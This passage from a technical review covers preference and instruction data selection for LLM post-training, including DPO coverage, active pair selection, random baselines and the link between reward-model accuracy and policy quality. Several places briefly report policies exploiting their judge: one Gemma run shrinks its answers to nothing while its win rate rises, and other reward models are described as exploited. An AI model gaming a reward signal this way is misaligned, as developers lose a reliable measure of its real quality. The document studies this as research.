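Evidence that matching data matters for policies comes from an experiment that had another purpose. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions. The model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly before DPO, 27.1% after training on UltraFeedback, and 46.6% after training on pairs made from other MMLU-Pro questions. The two kinds of training data differ in more than coverage, since the chosen answer in the MMLU-Pro pairs was always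 correct and the policy could also learn the test's format from them.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

If coverage matters, a developer who can afford only a limited number of labels should spend them on the comparisons that reveal the most. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a rule for this. A language model first writes many answers to each prompt, which is cheap, and annotators then label only selected pairs. For a policy trained with DPO on $n$ labels, the shortfall from the best possible policy is, up to constant factors,

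$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

The shortfall is in the full RLHF objective, reward minus the KL penalty. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ describes how much the selected comparisons reveal about each direction in which the policy's weights can move, and $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is its inverse on the directions that comparisons can reveal. The matrix $I$ describes how much moving the weights in each direction changes the policy's answers. Han and colleagues prove that DPO achieves this rate and that no other method of learning from the same comparisons can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

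Suppose that answers differ in two features, that each comparison reveals only one of them, and that an error in the first matters nine times as much. If a share $s$ of the labels goes to the first feature, the trace is $9/s + 1/(1-s)$. An even split gives 20, and the best split, three quarters to one quarter, gives 16, so the best split reaches the same quality with 20% fewer labels. Assigning every label to the more important feature makes the trace infinite, because the policy never learns about the other.

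The ideal selection depends on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance, so Han and colleagues use the reference model in its place. In simulations, this worked almost as well as knowing the best policy. Picking the answers that the reference model was most likely to write worked poorly and hardly improved with more labels. On-policy data may have the same problem, because a model that strongly favours a few answers provides little variety to compare.

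They also trained Pythia-2.8B on half of HH-RLHF, selected by their rule, and GPT-4.1 preferred its answers more often than those of a model trained on an arbitrary half. In another test, they trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews from 175 comparisons. When the rule chose the comparisons, the model got more reward at the same distance from the reference model. Both models are old and small, and both tests compared the rule only with an arbitrary choice of data, not with another selection method.

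A second rule is to label near-ties, pairs whose order is still in doubt. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, consider a reward model that must rank every pair in a fixed pool correctly. Suppose it estimates one score difference as 3, give or take 2, and another as 0.3, give or take 0.5. The first pair's order is already settled, but the second difference could still be negative, so Zhao and Jun would label the second pair. Many earlier methods would label the first, because its estimate is less certain.

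The Bradley-Terry model gives another reason to label close pairs. The information in a label is proportional to $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$, where $d$ is the true score difference. This is 0.25 for a tie and 0.045 for a difference of 3, so a label on a tied pair carries about 5.5 times as much information. When one response is much better, annotators nearly always prefer it, so another label reveals little about the size of the difference. On real preference data, Zhao and Jun's method needed fewer labels than earlier methods to reach the same reward-model accuracy.

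In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for full-scale training. They had 30 language models answer the UltraFeedback prompts and used different rules to pick one pair of answers per prompt. They then trained a reward model and a DPO policy on each resulting dataset, starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The policy score is an average over four benchmarks and was 50.6 before training. The reward-model score is from RewardBench 2 and started at 29.0.

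| Pair selected for each prompt | Gain of the policy | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best and worst of all 30 answers | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Always Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| The pair whose order is most uncertain | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are likely to be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |

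DeltaUCB uses a group of small reward models to estimate each answer's score and its uncertainty. It selects the pair with the largest gap between one answer's most optimistic score and the other's most pessimistic score. For example, answers scored 3 ± 1 and 1 ± 0.5 could differ by as much as 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. The rule therefore explores uncertain answers but avoids pairs of equally good ones.

Always comparing the same two Qwen models produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of diversity. Their reward models did well even on random pairs, which come from all 30 models. But the Qwen dataset is also the only one in the table without a judge, and Curci and colleagues showed that formatting alone is often enough to identify the larger of two models. A reward model that learns this shortcut will fail on test pairs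 where formatting doesn't indicate which response is better. The Qwen data also worked much worse when the policy was trained with IPO or SimPO instead of DPO.

Policies also needed fewer selected pairs than reward models did. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DeltaUCB or a similar rule gave better policies than training on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on a full dataset without active selection. A policy can already write good answers and may need only a small adjustment, whereas a reward model has to rank answers from many sources.

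Findings about near-ties probably disagree because the settings differ. Zhao and Jun assume that labels on close pairs contain only random errors and that the reward model's features are fixed, and they count a mistake on a close pair as heavily as any other. In practice, judges can be systematically wrong about close pairs, training changes the features, and many benchmarks test larger differences. Selecting the most uncertain pairs did not harm Melikidze's reward models, but the gain over random selection was less than 2 points, within the variation between runs. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues likewise found little or no gain from an uncertainty-based rule when policies trained on their own answers.

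### Full coverage in the wrong proportions

DPO can fail even when the dataset includes every relevant answer. Han and colleagues assume that the policy can represent the best solution exactly, but Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which it can't. The example has one prompt and three answers (good, best and poor) with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable weight $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, respectively. It starts with equal probabilities, so it covers every answer, but it can make the good answer more likely only by making the best one less likely.

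If nearly all comparisons are between the good and the poor answer, the labels correctly favour the good one. DPO then increases $\theta$, which lowers the probability of the best answer. If most comparisons are between the good and the best answer, DPO moves $\theta$ the other way. The table works this out for $\beta = 1$ and unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model:

| Comparisons | Good | Best | Poor | Average reward |
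|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Good–poor only | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| Good–best only | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| All three pairs equally often | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |

The failure can occur even when the dataset includes every pair. If the other two pairs share the remaining data equally, DPO moves in the wrong direction when good–poor comparisons make up more than about 65% of the dataset. More data in the same proportions would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited labels.

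RLHF would avoid this mistake if its reward model could give each answer its own score. The reward model would then score the best answer highest, however rarely that answer appeared, and the policy would move in the right direction. But a reward model that can't represent the true preferences has the same problem as the policy. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that training weights each error by how often the dataset compares that pair, so the model fits common comparisons at the expense of rare ones.

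Real policies have billions of weights but far more possible answers, so Gopalan and colleagues expect the same kind of conflict in them. Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to each answer's implicit reward during training to account for preferences that the policy can't express. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO. The gain is consistent with their explanation, but the experiment did not vary the proportions of the pairs, so it can't show how often badly proportioned data harms real models.

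## The view that selecting data by such properties adds little over random choice

Any property that makes a dataset good can also be used to select from it, by scoring every example and keeping the best. Sceptics argue that such a selection should be tested against a random sample of the same size from the same data. Papers that propose a selection rule often compare their selection with the full dataset instead. Beating the full dataset is weak evidence for a rule, because random subsets often beat it too. Deng and colleagues found this on two of three preference datasets. Most of the direct evidence comes from instruction data.

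### Common scores for instruction data

| Score | Computation | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Judged quality | A language model rates each example, for instance from 1 to 5 | Highest ratings |
| Length | Number of tokens in the answer | Longest answers |
| Perplexity | How badly the base model predicts the text | Highest or middle values |
| Instruction difficulty (IFD) | Loss on the answer given the prompt, divided by loss on the answer alone | Highest ratios |
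| Diversity | Similarity of a candidate to the examples already chosen | Candidates unlike the earlier choices |
| Embedding similarity | Cosine between the vectors of a candidate and of an example from the target task | Most similar |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | Cosine between the weight changes that the two examples would cause | Most similar |

IFD is a common stand-in for complexity. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$,

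$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{-\log p(y\mid x)}{-\log p(y)}$$

Suppose a model's loss on an answer is 1.5 when it sees the answer alone. If adding the prompt lowers the loss to 0.6, the ratio of the second loss to the first is 0.4, and the example counts as easy. If the prompt lowers it only to 1.35, the ratio is 0.9, and the example counts as hard and worth training on. An answer unrelated to its prompt also scores close to 1, so a bad example can look like a difficult one.

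The two similarity scores need a query set of a few dozen or a few hundred examples of the task the developer cares about. A common procedure takes the most similar remaining candidate for each query in turn and repeats until the budget is used up.

### Selecting a few thousand examples

Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, tested four rules for selecting training data on LLaMA-7B: judged quality, length, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), and DEITA, which rates quality and then skips candidates that resemble earlier choices. They selected between 1,000 and 10,000 examples from four datasets, in more than 60 configurations. Only DEITA consistently beat random samples on AlpacaEval, and its lead shrank as the number of selected examples grew.

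The ranking of the selection rules changed with the sample size and the benchmark. On Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks, IFD was the best rule for choosing 5,000 examples and the worst for choosing 10,000. (Any two selections of 10,000 from this dataset share at least 5,000 examples, so much of the second ranking may be noise.) Random samples came last on MMLU but did well on a broader set of tasks, and a rule's AlpacaEval win rate barely predicted its IFEval score.

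Scoring can also cost more than it saves. Training on all 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset cost about $16, while scoring them cost $111 with IFD, $34 with DEITA and $13 with GPT-3.5's quality ratings. Selection would compare more favorably if the developer were training a much larger model or could reuse the scores.

One result in the study supports the rules. Diddee and Ippolito also drew random samples only from examples that no rule had selected, and these usually produced the worst models. Either the rules recognise better examples, or the remaining examples are unrepresentative because they include none of the longest answers. An ordinary random sample evidently includes enough good examples to perform about as well as the rules' selections.

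LLaMA-7B dates from 2023, and developers train released models on far more than 10,000 examples. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) took several selection methods that need no outside judge and retested them on two pools of about a million examples each. Almost none significantly beat random selection. Variety mattered more than quality, and answer length was a better quality score than more elaborate measures.

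### Selecting from millions of examples

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. The pool held 5.8 million examples, all the data that the developers of the open model Tülu 2 had considered before narrowing it down. Its quality was uneven, and most of it came from two large collections. The team used two kinds of random sample, a plain one and a balanced one that takes equal numbers from each source dataset until a source runs out. They trained Llama 2 7B on each selection and averaged its scores over seven benchmarks. The first two columns of results use a separate selection and model for each benchmark, while the last column uses one selection for all seven.

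| Selection | 10,000 of 200,000 | 10,000 of 5.8 million | 326,000 of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Embeddings (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Embeddings (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 44.2 | – | – |
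| Hidden states (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Perplexity and IFD did worse than random samples everywhere, and worse still when selecting from a larger pool, perhaps because it contains more of the odd examples that score highest. Selecting by a score can also narrow the data. Ivison and colleagues found that perplexity and IFD each favoured particular source datasets. The model trained on 326,000 examples selected by IFD reached 57.4 on AlpacaEval, 14 points above balanced random, but only 17.0 on the reading comprehension test SQuAD, where balanced random reached 87.9.

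RDS+ is the clear exception. It compares examples using a weighted average of the hidden states (internal vectors) of the model that the developer plans to train. Training on the 326,000 examples it selected worked about as well as training on the entire pool. But RDS+ used sample questions from the benchmarks to select examples, while random selection did not. It still scored 50.4 when the queries came from Arena-Hard instead, but only 47.8, barely above balanced random selection, when they came from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations.

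The choice of queries looks even more important on a second pool, from Tülu 3. Ivison and colleagues selected 939,000 examples from it to train Llama 3.1 8B. RDS+ scored 76.1 with benchmark queries, and balanced random selection scored 74.7. Arena-Hard queries had worked as a substitute on the first pool, but here they lowered the RDS+ score to 67.3, about seven points below balanced random selection. Both random samples beat the official Tülu 3 mixture, which scored 73.3.

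RDS+ has to run a model over the whole pool before training starts. With that computation included, RDS+ was more efficient than balanced random selection only when selecting about 326,000 examples or more.

### Similarity, perplexity and whole datasets

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, tested whether examples closer to a target task train better models. They sorted a sample of the Tülu 2 pool into ten groups by distance from the task and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. When they measured distance with gradients, closer groups reliably gave a lower loss on the target examples. Distances based on embeddings or hidden states predicted the loss poorly, and with each of these measures the farthest group did best on at least one task.

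A lower loss didn't guarantee a better score, however. On four of the five tasks, the group closest by embeddings had a higher loss than the group closest by gradients but still scored better. Targeted selection mostly beat random sampling with 500 or 1,000 examples, but random sampling often did as well by 10,000. With another pool, Dolci Instruct, the gradient method lost its lead over the methods that need less compute.

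Nayak and colleagues mostly favour gradients for measuring similarity, while Ivison and colleagues favour hidden states. The choice of benchmarks explains much of this apparent disagreement. In Ivison's smaller pool, the hidden-state method RDS+ led the gradient method LESS by 2.2 points on average, but by 12.2 on one coding benchmark. Without that benchmark, the average lead is about half a point.

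In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) compared whole datasets rather than selections from them. They produced 1,070 fine-tuned models from 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters and ten instruction datasets, usually with 1,000 random examples from each. The dataset's perplexity under the base model was the best predictor of improvement, with lower perplexity predicting greater improvement. Answer length predicted the results only modestly, and topic similarity between the dataset and the benchmark was a weaker predictor than perplexity.

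This fits the poor results of selecting the highest-perplexity examples, though neither study selected the lowest-perplexity examples from a pool. Ten datasets are also too few to separate the effect of perplexity from that of their other differences, and the same dataset often helped one model more than another. However, two findings by Harada and colleagues support the sceptics. LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully curated examples, brought no substantial gains over equally small random samples of the ordinary datasets Alpaca and UltraChat. Models trained on 20,000 examples were also not consistently more accurate than models trained on 1,000, which leaves little room for better selection to improve accuracy.

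### Why random samples do well

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, using 1% to 75% of the data. They selected questions with five scores that measured how hard each question was for the model, based for example on how little confidence the model had in the right answer or how much that confidence varied during training. No score gave the best results on all three sets, and random samples were always competitive and often best. They offer an explanation for this based on coverage.

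To measure coverage, they grouped the training examples into clusters by the model's own embeddings. If $P$ gives each cluster's share of the full dataset and $Q$ its share of the selection, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The divergence is zero when the selection has the same mix of clusters as the dataset. If two clusters are equally large and a rule takes 90% of its examples from one of them, the divergence is 0.10. Random samples had the lowest average divergence at every budget. Across methods, divergence and accuracy had a rank correlation between −0.71 and −0.90, depending on the model and the dataset. Part of this correlation may reflect selection size, because a larger selection resembles the dataset more closely and also trains a better model.

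Pandia and colleagues then selected for coverage alone, by grouping the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and taking one example from each. On the multiple-choice sets, this did about as well as random choice, and its results were steadier as the budget grew. The explanation predicts this tie, since a random sample of a fairly uniform dataset already covers it. On the much more varied Tülu 3 mixture, the cluster method beat random samples and every other method at small budgets.

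### Choosing among a policy's own answers

For preference data, the most direct test is *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Oh and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B with online DPO, in which a judge labelled only some pairs of the policy's fresh answers. One version picked these pairs at random. The other first ranked prompts by the policy's uncertainty, estimated from its $M$ answers to each prompt as

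$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(m)}\mid x\big)$$

It first selected the most uncertain prompts, then took the pairs with the largest implicit margins from that set. The first step tends to favour prompts with long answers, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability.

The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model (DeBERTa) through a safety model (Beaver) and a strong reward model (Skywork) to three versions of GPT-5. In each run the win rate against the starting policy came from the judge that had guided training, so a policy could raise it by exploiting the judge. The team therefore also tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. The table shows six of the 27 comparisons, each averaged over several runs, with the accuracy change in percentage points:

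| Task, policy and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
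| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons, including all six with a GPT-5 judge, though many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. One cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 9 seconds with random choice and 181 seconds with selection. Saving expensive human labels would justify the extra time, but both methods used the same number of labels and selection brought no consistent gain.

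The exception is Gemma-2B on harmlessness. Choosing data at random sometimes destroyed this model's general ability, and selecting by data properties prevented the collapse under both the Beaver and the DeBERTa judge. In one Gemma run that collapsed under the Beaver judge, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero within 500 steps, while the win rate rose above 70%.

Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may stabilise fragile models, but the evidence is weak. Each setting had only three runs, and one collapsed run among the three would produce roughly the reported averages and spreads. On UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B with the DeBERTa judge lost accuracy with selection but not with random choice.

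The team notes that its models had at most 7 billion parameters and that its preference data came from only two datasets. It also tried only one selection rule, and a rule based on diversity might do better. The pool also matters, because both versions chose among fresh answers from the policy itself, which Oh and colleagues think are informative enough for almost any sample to work.

### Scores fitted to the target model

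Those who still select data reply that the failed scores treat an example's value as fixed, when it depends on the model. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-DPO*, therefore measure how the target model responds to each example. Despite its name, the method selects instruction data, in this case questions about images with worked answers. It has four steps:

1. Pick about 5% of the examples, spread widely over the dataset.
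2. Give the target model one temporary training update on a batch of 1,024 of them, record how far the loss on each example falls, and undo the update. Repeat this with 16 batches.
3. Treat the example with the larger fall as the winner of each pair in a batch, and train a small scoring network on these pairs with a loss like that of a reward model.
4. Score the whole dataset with the network. Then build the selection one example at a time, adding up this score, a quality rating from another model, and the example's distance from those already chosen.

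The method was tested against random selection at equal size, and it won clearly. On Vision-Flan, a dataset of 186,000 examples, the table gives the average performance of LLaVA-1.5-7B as a percentage of what it reaches with all the data:

| Share of data | Random | Data-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.0 | 100.8 |
| 10% | 95.3 | 102.6 |
| 15% | 93.8 | 102.7 |

At the smallest budget, more than a third of Data-DPO's lead over random samples comes from one of the 13 benchmark scores, the English version of MMBench. Data-DPO also beat random samples by 2 to 9 points on a second dataset and with other target models.

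However, most of the gain comes from selecting for quality and diversity rather than from fitting the score to the target model. With 10% of the data, selecting by the target model's score alone reached 92.3, three points below random choice, because it concentrated on a narrow set of easily learned examples. Selecting by quality and diversity without that score reached 100.2, and using all three reached 102.6. Quality and diversity alone therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement over random choice.

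The fitted score is also sensitive to small changes in the model used to compute it. When Sun and colleagues took the measurements on a copy of the model that had already trained on a random 5% of the data, the result at the smallest budget fell from 100.8 to 93.2, no better than a random sample. They read this as proof that the score must come from the exact model to be trained. It also means a developer can't reuse the scores after even a little more training.

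A second reply concerns datasets for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, combine several properties into one score for a whole dataset:

$$Q = w_1S_1 + w_2S_2 + w_3S_3$$

$S_1$ covers whether the answers in the data are consistent and checkable, whether the problems are learnable, and how few of them also appear in the benchmarks. $S_2$ and $S_3$ are based on how much training improves a model's average accuracy on a validation set and its chance of solving a problem at least once in four attempts. Both carry more weight for larger models.

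Across six datasets, $Q$ had a rank correlation with benchmark results of 0.94 for an 8B model and 0.60 for a 1.7B model. A random ordering of six datasets would reach 0.60 or more about one time in eight. The 0.94 correlation is impressive, but it is not really a prediction from the data alone, because $Q$ includes measured gains from training. Huang and colleagues also chose the weights by trying many combinations, and some of the weights are hard to interpret. With the weights for a 1B model, problems that the model could solve before training but not afterwards raise a dataset's learnability, while problems it learned to solve lower it. With those for an 8B model, learning to solve a problem counts strongly in the dataset's favour.

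They report no test of $Q$ against random selection at equal size. They built a new dataset, DAPO++, by replacing leaked benchmark problems in an existing one with learnable problems from a rarely used source. DAPO++ ranked first for both models, but it beat the original dataset by only 0.3 points for the 8B model and 0.7 for the smaller one. Without a version that uses random replacements, it is unclear whether choosing learnable problems contributed to its lead.

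### Good pools and mixed pools

A random sample tends to have the same faults as its pool. If 30% of the answers in a pool are wrong, about 3,000 of 10,000 random examples will be wrong. If a topic makes up one example in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. Neither problem matters much when the pool is clean and fairly uniform, like the multiple-choice sets, or when it consists of a capable policy's own answers and a good judge labels them. In these cases random choice is a strong baseline, and the tests above give little reason to use anything else.

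Selection can improve more on random choice when the pool is mixed or faulty. Balancing the sources added 3 points to a random sample of 326,000 examples from the Tülu 2 pool. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports that its method beat the best of nine baselines, including random choice, by 1 to 3% when each selected 10,000 examples. The method's advantage over training on all the data was largest on the noisier pools, and was 4.9 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one of them. Preference data shows the same pattern. Melikidze and colleagues used answers from 30 models of very different quality, and pairs with a large plausible gap produced much better policies than random pairs.

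The distinction has exceptions on both sides. A bad score can fail even on a mixed pool, since perplexity and IFD did worse than random samples on the most mixed pool, and balancing the sources of the Tülu 3 pool gained only 0.1 points. Vision-Flan is a carefully checked collection, but random samples of it still scored 7 to 9 points below Data-DPO. It spans 187 tasks, which suggests that a pool's variety matters as well as its cleanliness. A balanced random sample takes almost no compute to draw, so it is a fairer baseline for a new selection rule than either the full dataset or a plain random sample.

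## Does an accurate reward model produce a good policy?

Many of the experiments above judge a dataset by the accuracy of a reward model trained on it. This takes far less compute than tuning a policy on every candidate dataset, but developers who use RLHF can rely on it only if accurate reward models produce good policies. For DPO, reward-model accuracy is an even weaker guide to policy quality. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, the dataset that produced the best DPO policy also produced the worst reward model.

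### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) presented early evidence that a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. They trained T5 policies, small even for the time, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They trained these reward models for between 2 and 5,730 steps, which gave accuracies from 44% to 77%, and then tuned the policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. On all three tasks, moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones.

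The evidence for the paradox was weak. Three other reward models scored the policies, and their accuracies (70%, 78% and 71%) were hardly better than those of the best reward models used in training. A policy could therefore score lower because the reward model judging it made different mistakes from the one that trained it. Longer training also changes the size of a reward model's scores as well as its ranking of answers, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of accuracy. Chen and colleagues suspected overfitting. They also noticed that the reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable scores than the most accurate one on relevance, but less variable scores on factuality.

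### How a correct ranking can give a weak signal

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. It makes answers that score above the policy's average more likely and answers that score below it less likely, and the push grows with the distance from the average. For a simplified policy with one adjustable number $\theta_y$ per answer, and without the KL penalty, the slope of the objective is

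$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's answers. Suppose that a policy writes four answers with equal probability, and that two reward models rank them in the same, correct order. The last column shows how often the policy writes the best answer after one update with a step size of 1:

| Scores of the four answers | Accuracy | Variance | Best answer after one update |
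|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 1.25 | 35.0% |
| 2.40, 2.45, 2.55, 2.60 | 100% | 0.006 | 25.6% |

The policy wrote the best answer 25% of the time before training, so training on the closely spaced scores hardly changed it. More updates would help only a limited amount, because the KL penalty also limits how far training can move the policy. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the ideal policy almost always writes the best answer under the widely spaced scores, but only 51% of the time under the closely spaced ones.

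Razin and colleagues call the variance of the scores over the answers a policy would write the reward variance. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

When the reward variance is low, the objective is flat around the starting policy. The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is provably at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. A variance 200 times lower, as in the table, makes the minimum time about six times longer. The actual time can be longer than this minimum, since the initial gradient toward the best answer is 15 times weaker.

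They also prove that a very inaccurate reward model can improve a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one. For example, a reward model might give one excellent answer a high score and rank thousands of others backwards, all with low scores. It would get nearly every pair wrong, but the policy would quickly move to the excellent answer. The proof assumes exact gradients and the simplified policy with one number per answer. It covers the early part of training, before the policy has had time to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

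Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because the variance comes only from answers the policy is likely to write. A reward model that scores working programs high and everything else low gives a strong signal to a policy that writes working programs half the time. A policy that never writes a working program gets the same low score for every answer, so it learns nothing.

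### Whether rescaling the scores solves the problem

One remedy is to stretch the closely spaced scores. Subtracting their mean and multiplying by 15 gives −1.5, −0.75, 0.75 and 1.5, which would train the policy in almost the same way as the widely spaced scores.

Razin and colleagues put all reward models in their experiments on the same scale by normalizing each model's scores with a single mean and standard deviation, computed over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. This corrects for scores that are close together on every prompt, but not for scores that separate answers well on some prompts and barely on others. They created this uneven separation in their low-variance test case by shrinking the true scores to a thousandth of their size on half of the prompts.

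Multiplying the scores by a larger factor did not change the results in preliminary tests. Training estimates the slope from a few sampled answers per prompt. When the true slope is tiny, the estimate may be mostly noise, and multiplying the scores enlarges that noise too. Reward variance was still linked to progress under a second way of normalizing, based on the average variance within prompts.

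GRPO normalizes more aggressively, because it usually divides by the spread of the answers' scores for each prompt. It would turn the closely spaced scores into −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26, and the widely spaced ones into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the two reward models would train the policy almost identically. The theoretical problem with accurate but flat reward models may therefore matter less for GRPO. Razin and colleagues did not test this on the reward model with shrunken scores; they ran GRPO only to compare public reward models across policies. A drawback of GRPO's normalization is that it also magnifies meaningless score differences, such as those between four equally good answers.

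### What the variance experiments can separate

In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B as the policy and treated the scores of ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, replacing anywhere from none to all of the dataset's answer pairs with pairs of the policy's own answers. They also tested a sixth, the perfectly accurate reward model with shrunken scores.

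| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass over the training prompts, the policy's gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance. The gain's correlation with the reward model's accuracy was −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the policy's answers and −0.51 when it was measured on UltraFeedback's. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

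The negative figure for the policy's own answers is due in large part to the artificial sixth model. Among the other five, accuracy on those answers is almost perfectly correlated with reward variance (above 0.99), so the experiment can't show which of them matters. Both rank the five reward models in the same order, which is nearly the reverse of their order by accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers. Razin and colleagues also found that reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback's answers but inaccurate on the policy's gave bad results and tended to be exploited. Much of the apparent failure of accuracy may therefore come from measuring it on other models' answers.

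The results also depend on when training stops. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of only 0.256. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner than those from the true reward and could turn into losses.

A second experiment used four public reward models with RewardBench scores of 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4 to tune several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The best reward model differed between starting policies and was not always the most accurate one. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in its own scores but not in the true reward, so high reward variance is of little use when the reward model is too inaccurate.

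### Seventeen reward models for one policy

For *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues used PPO to tune the same starting policy, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, separately with each of 17 reward models. They scored the resulting policies on nine standard benchmarks, where the starting policy averaged 54.1. They also tested each reward model in best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates N answers to a prompt (16 in this study), and the reward model selects one.

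| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, trained on Tülu data or Tülu plus Skywork data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Built on Tülu, deliberately trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Built on Tülu, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

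The nine reward models in the top row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies differ by only 1.2. The correlation between the two scores within this group is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with only nine models. Across all 17 models the correlation is 0.72, but it drops to 0.21 without the one reward model that scored 6.1.

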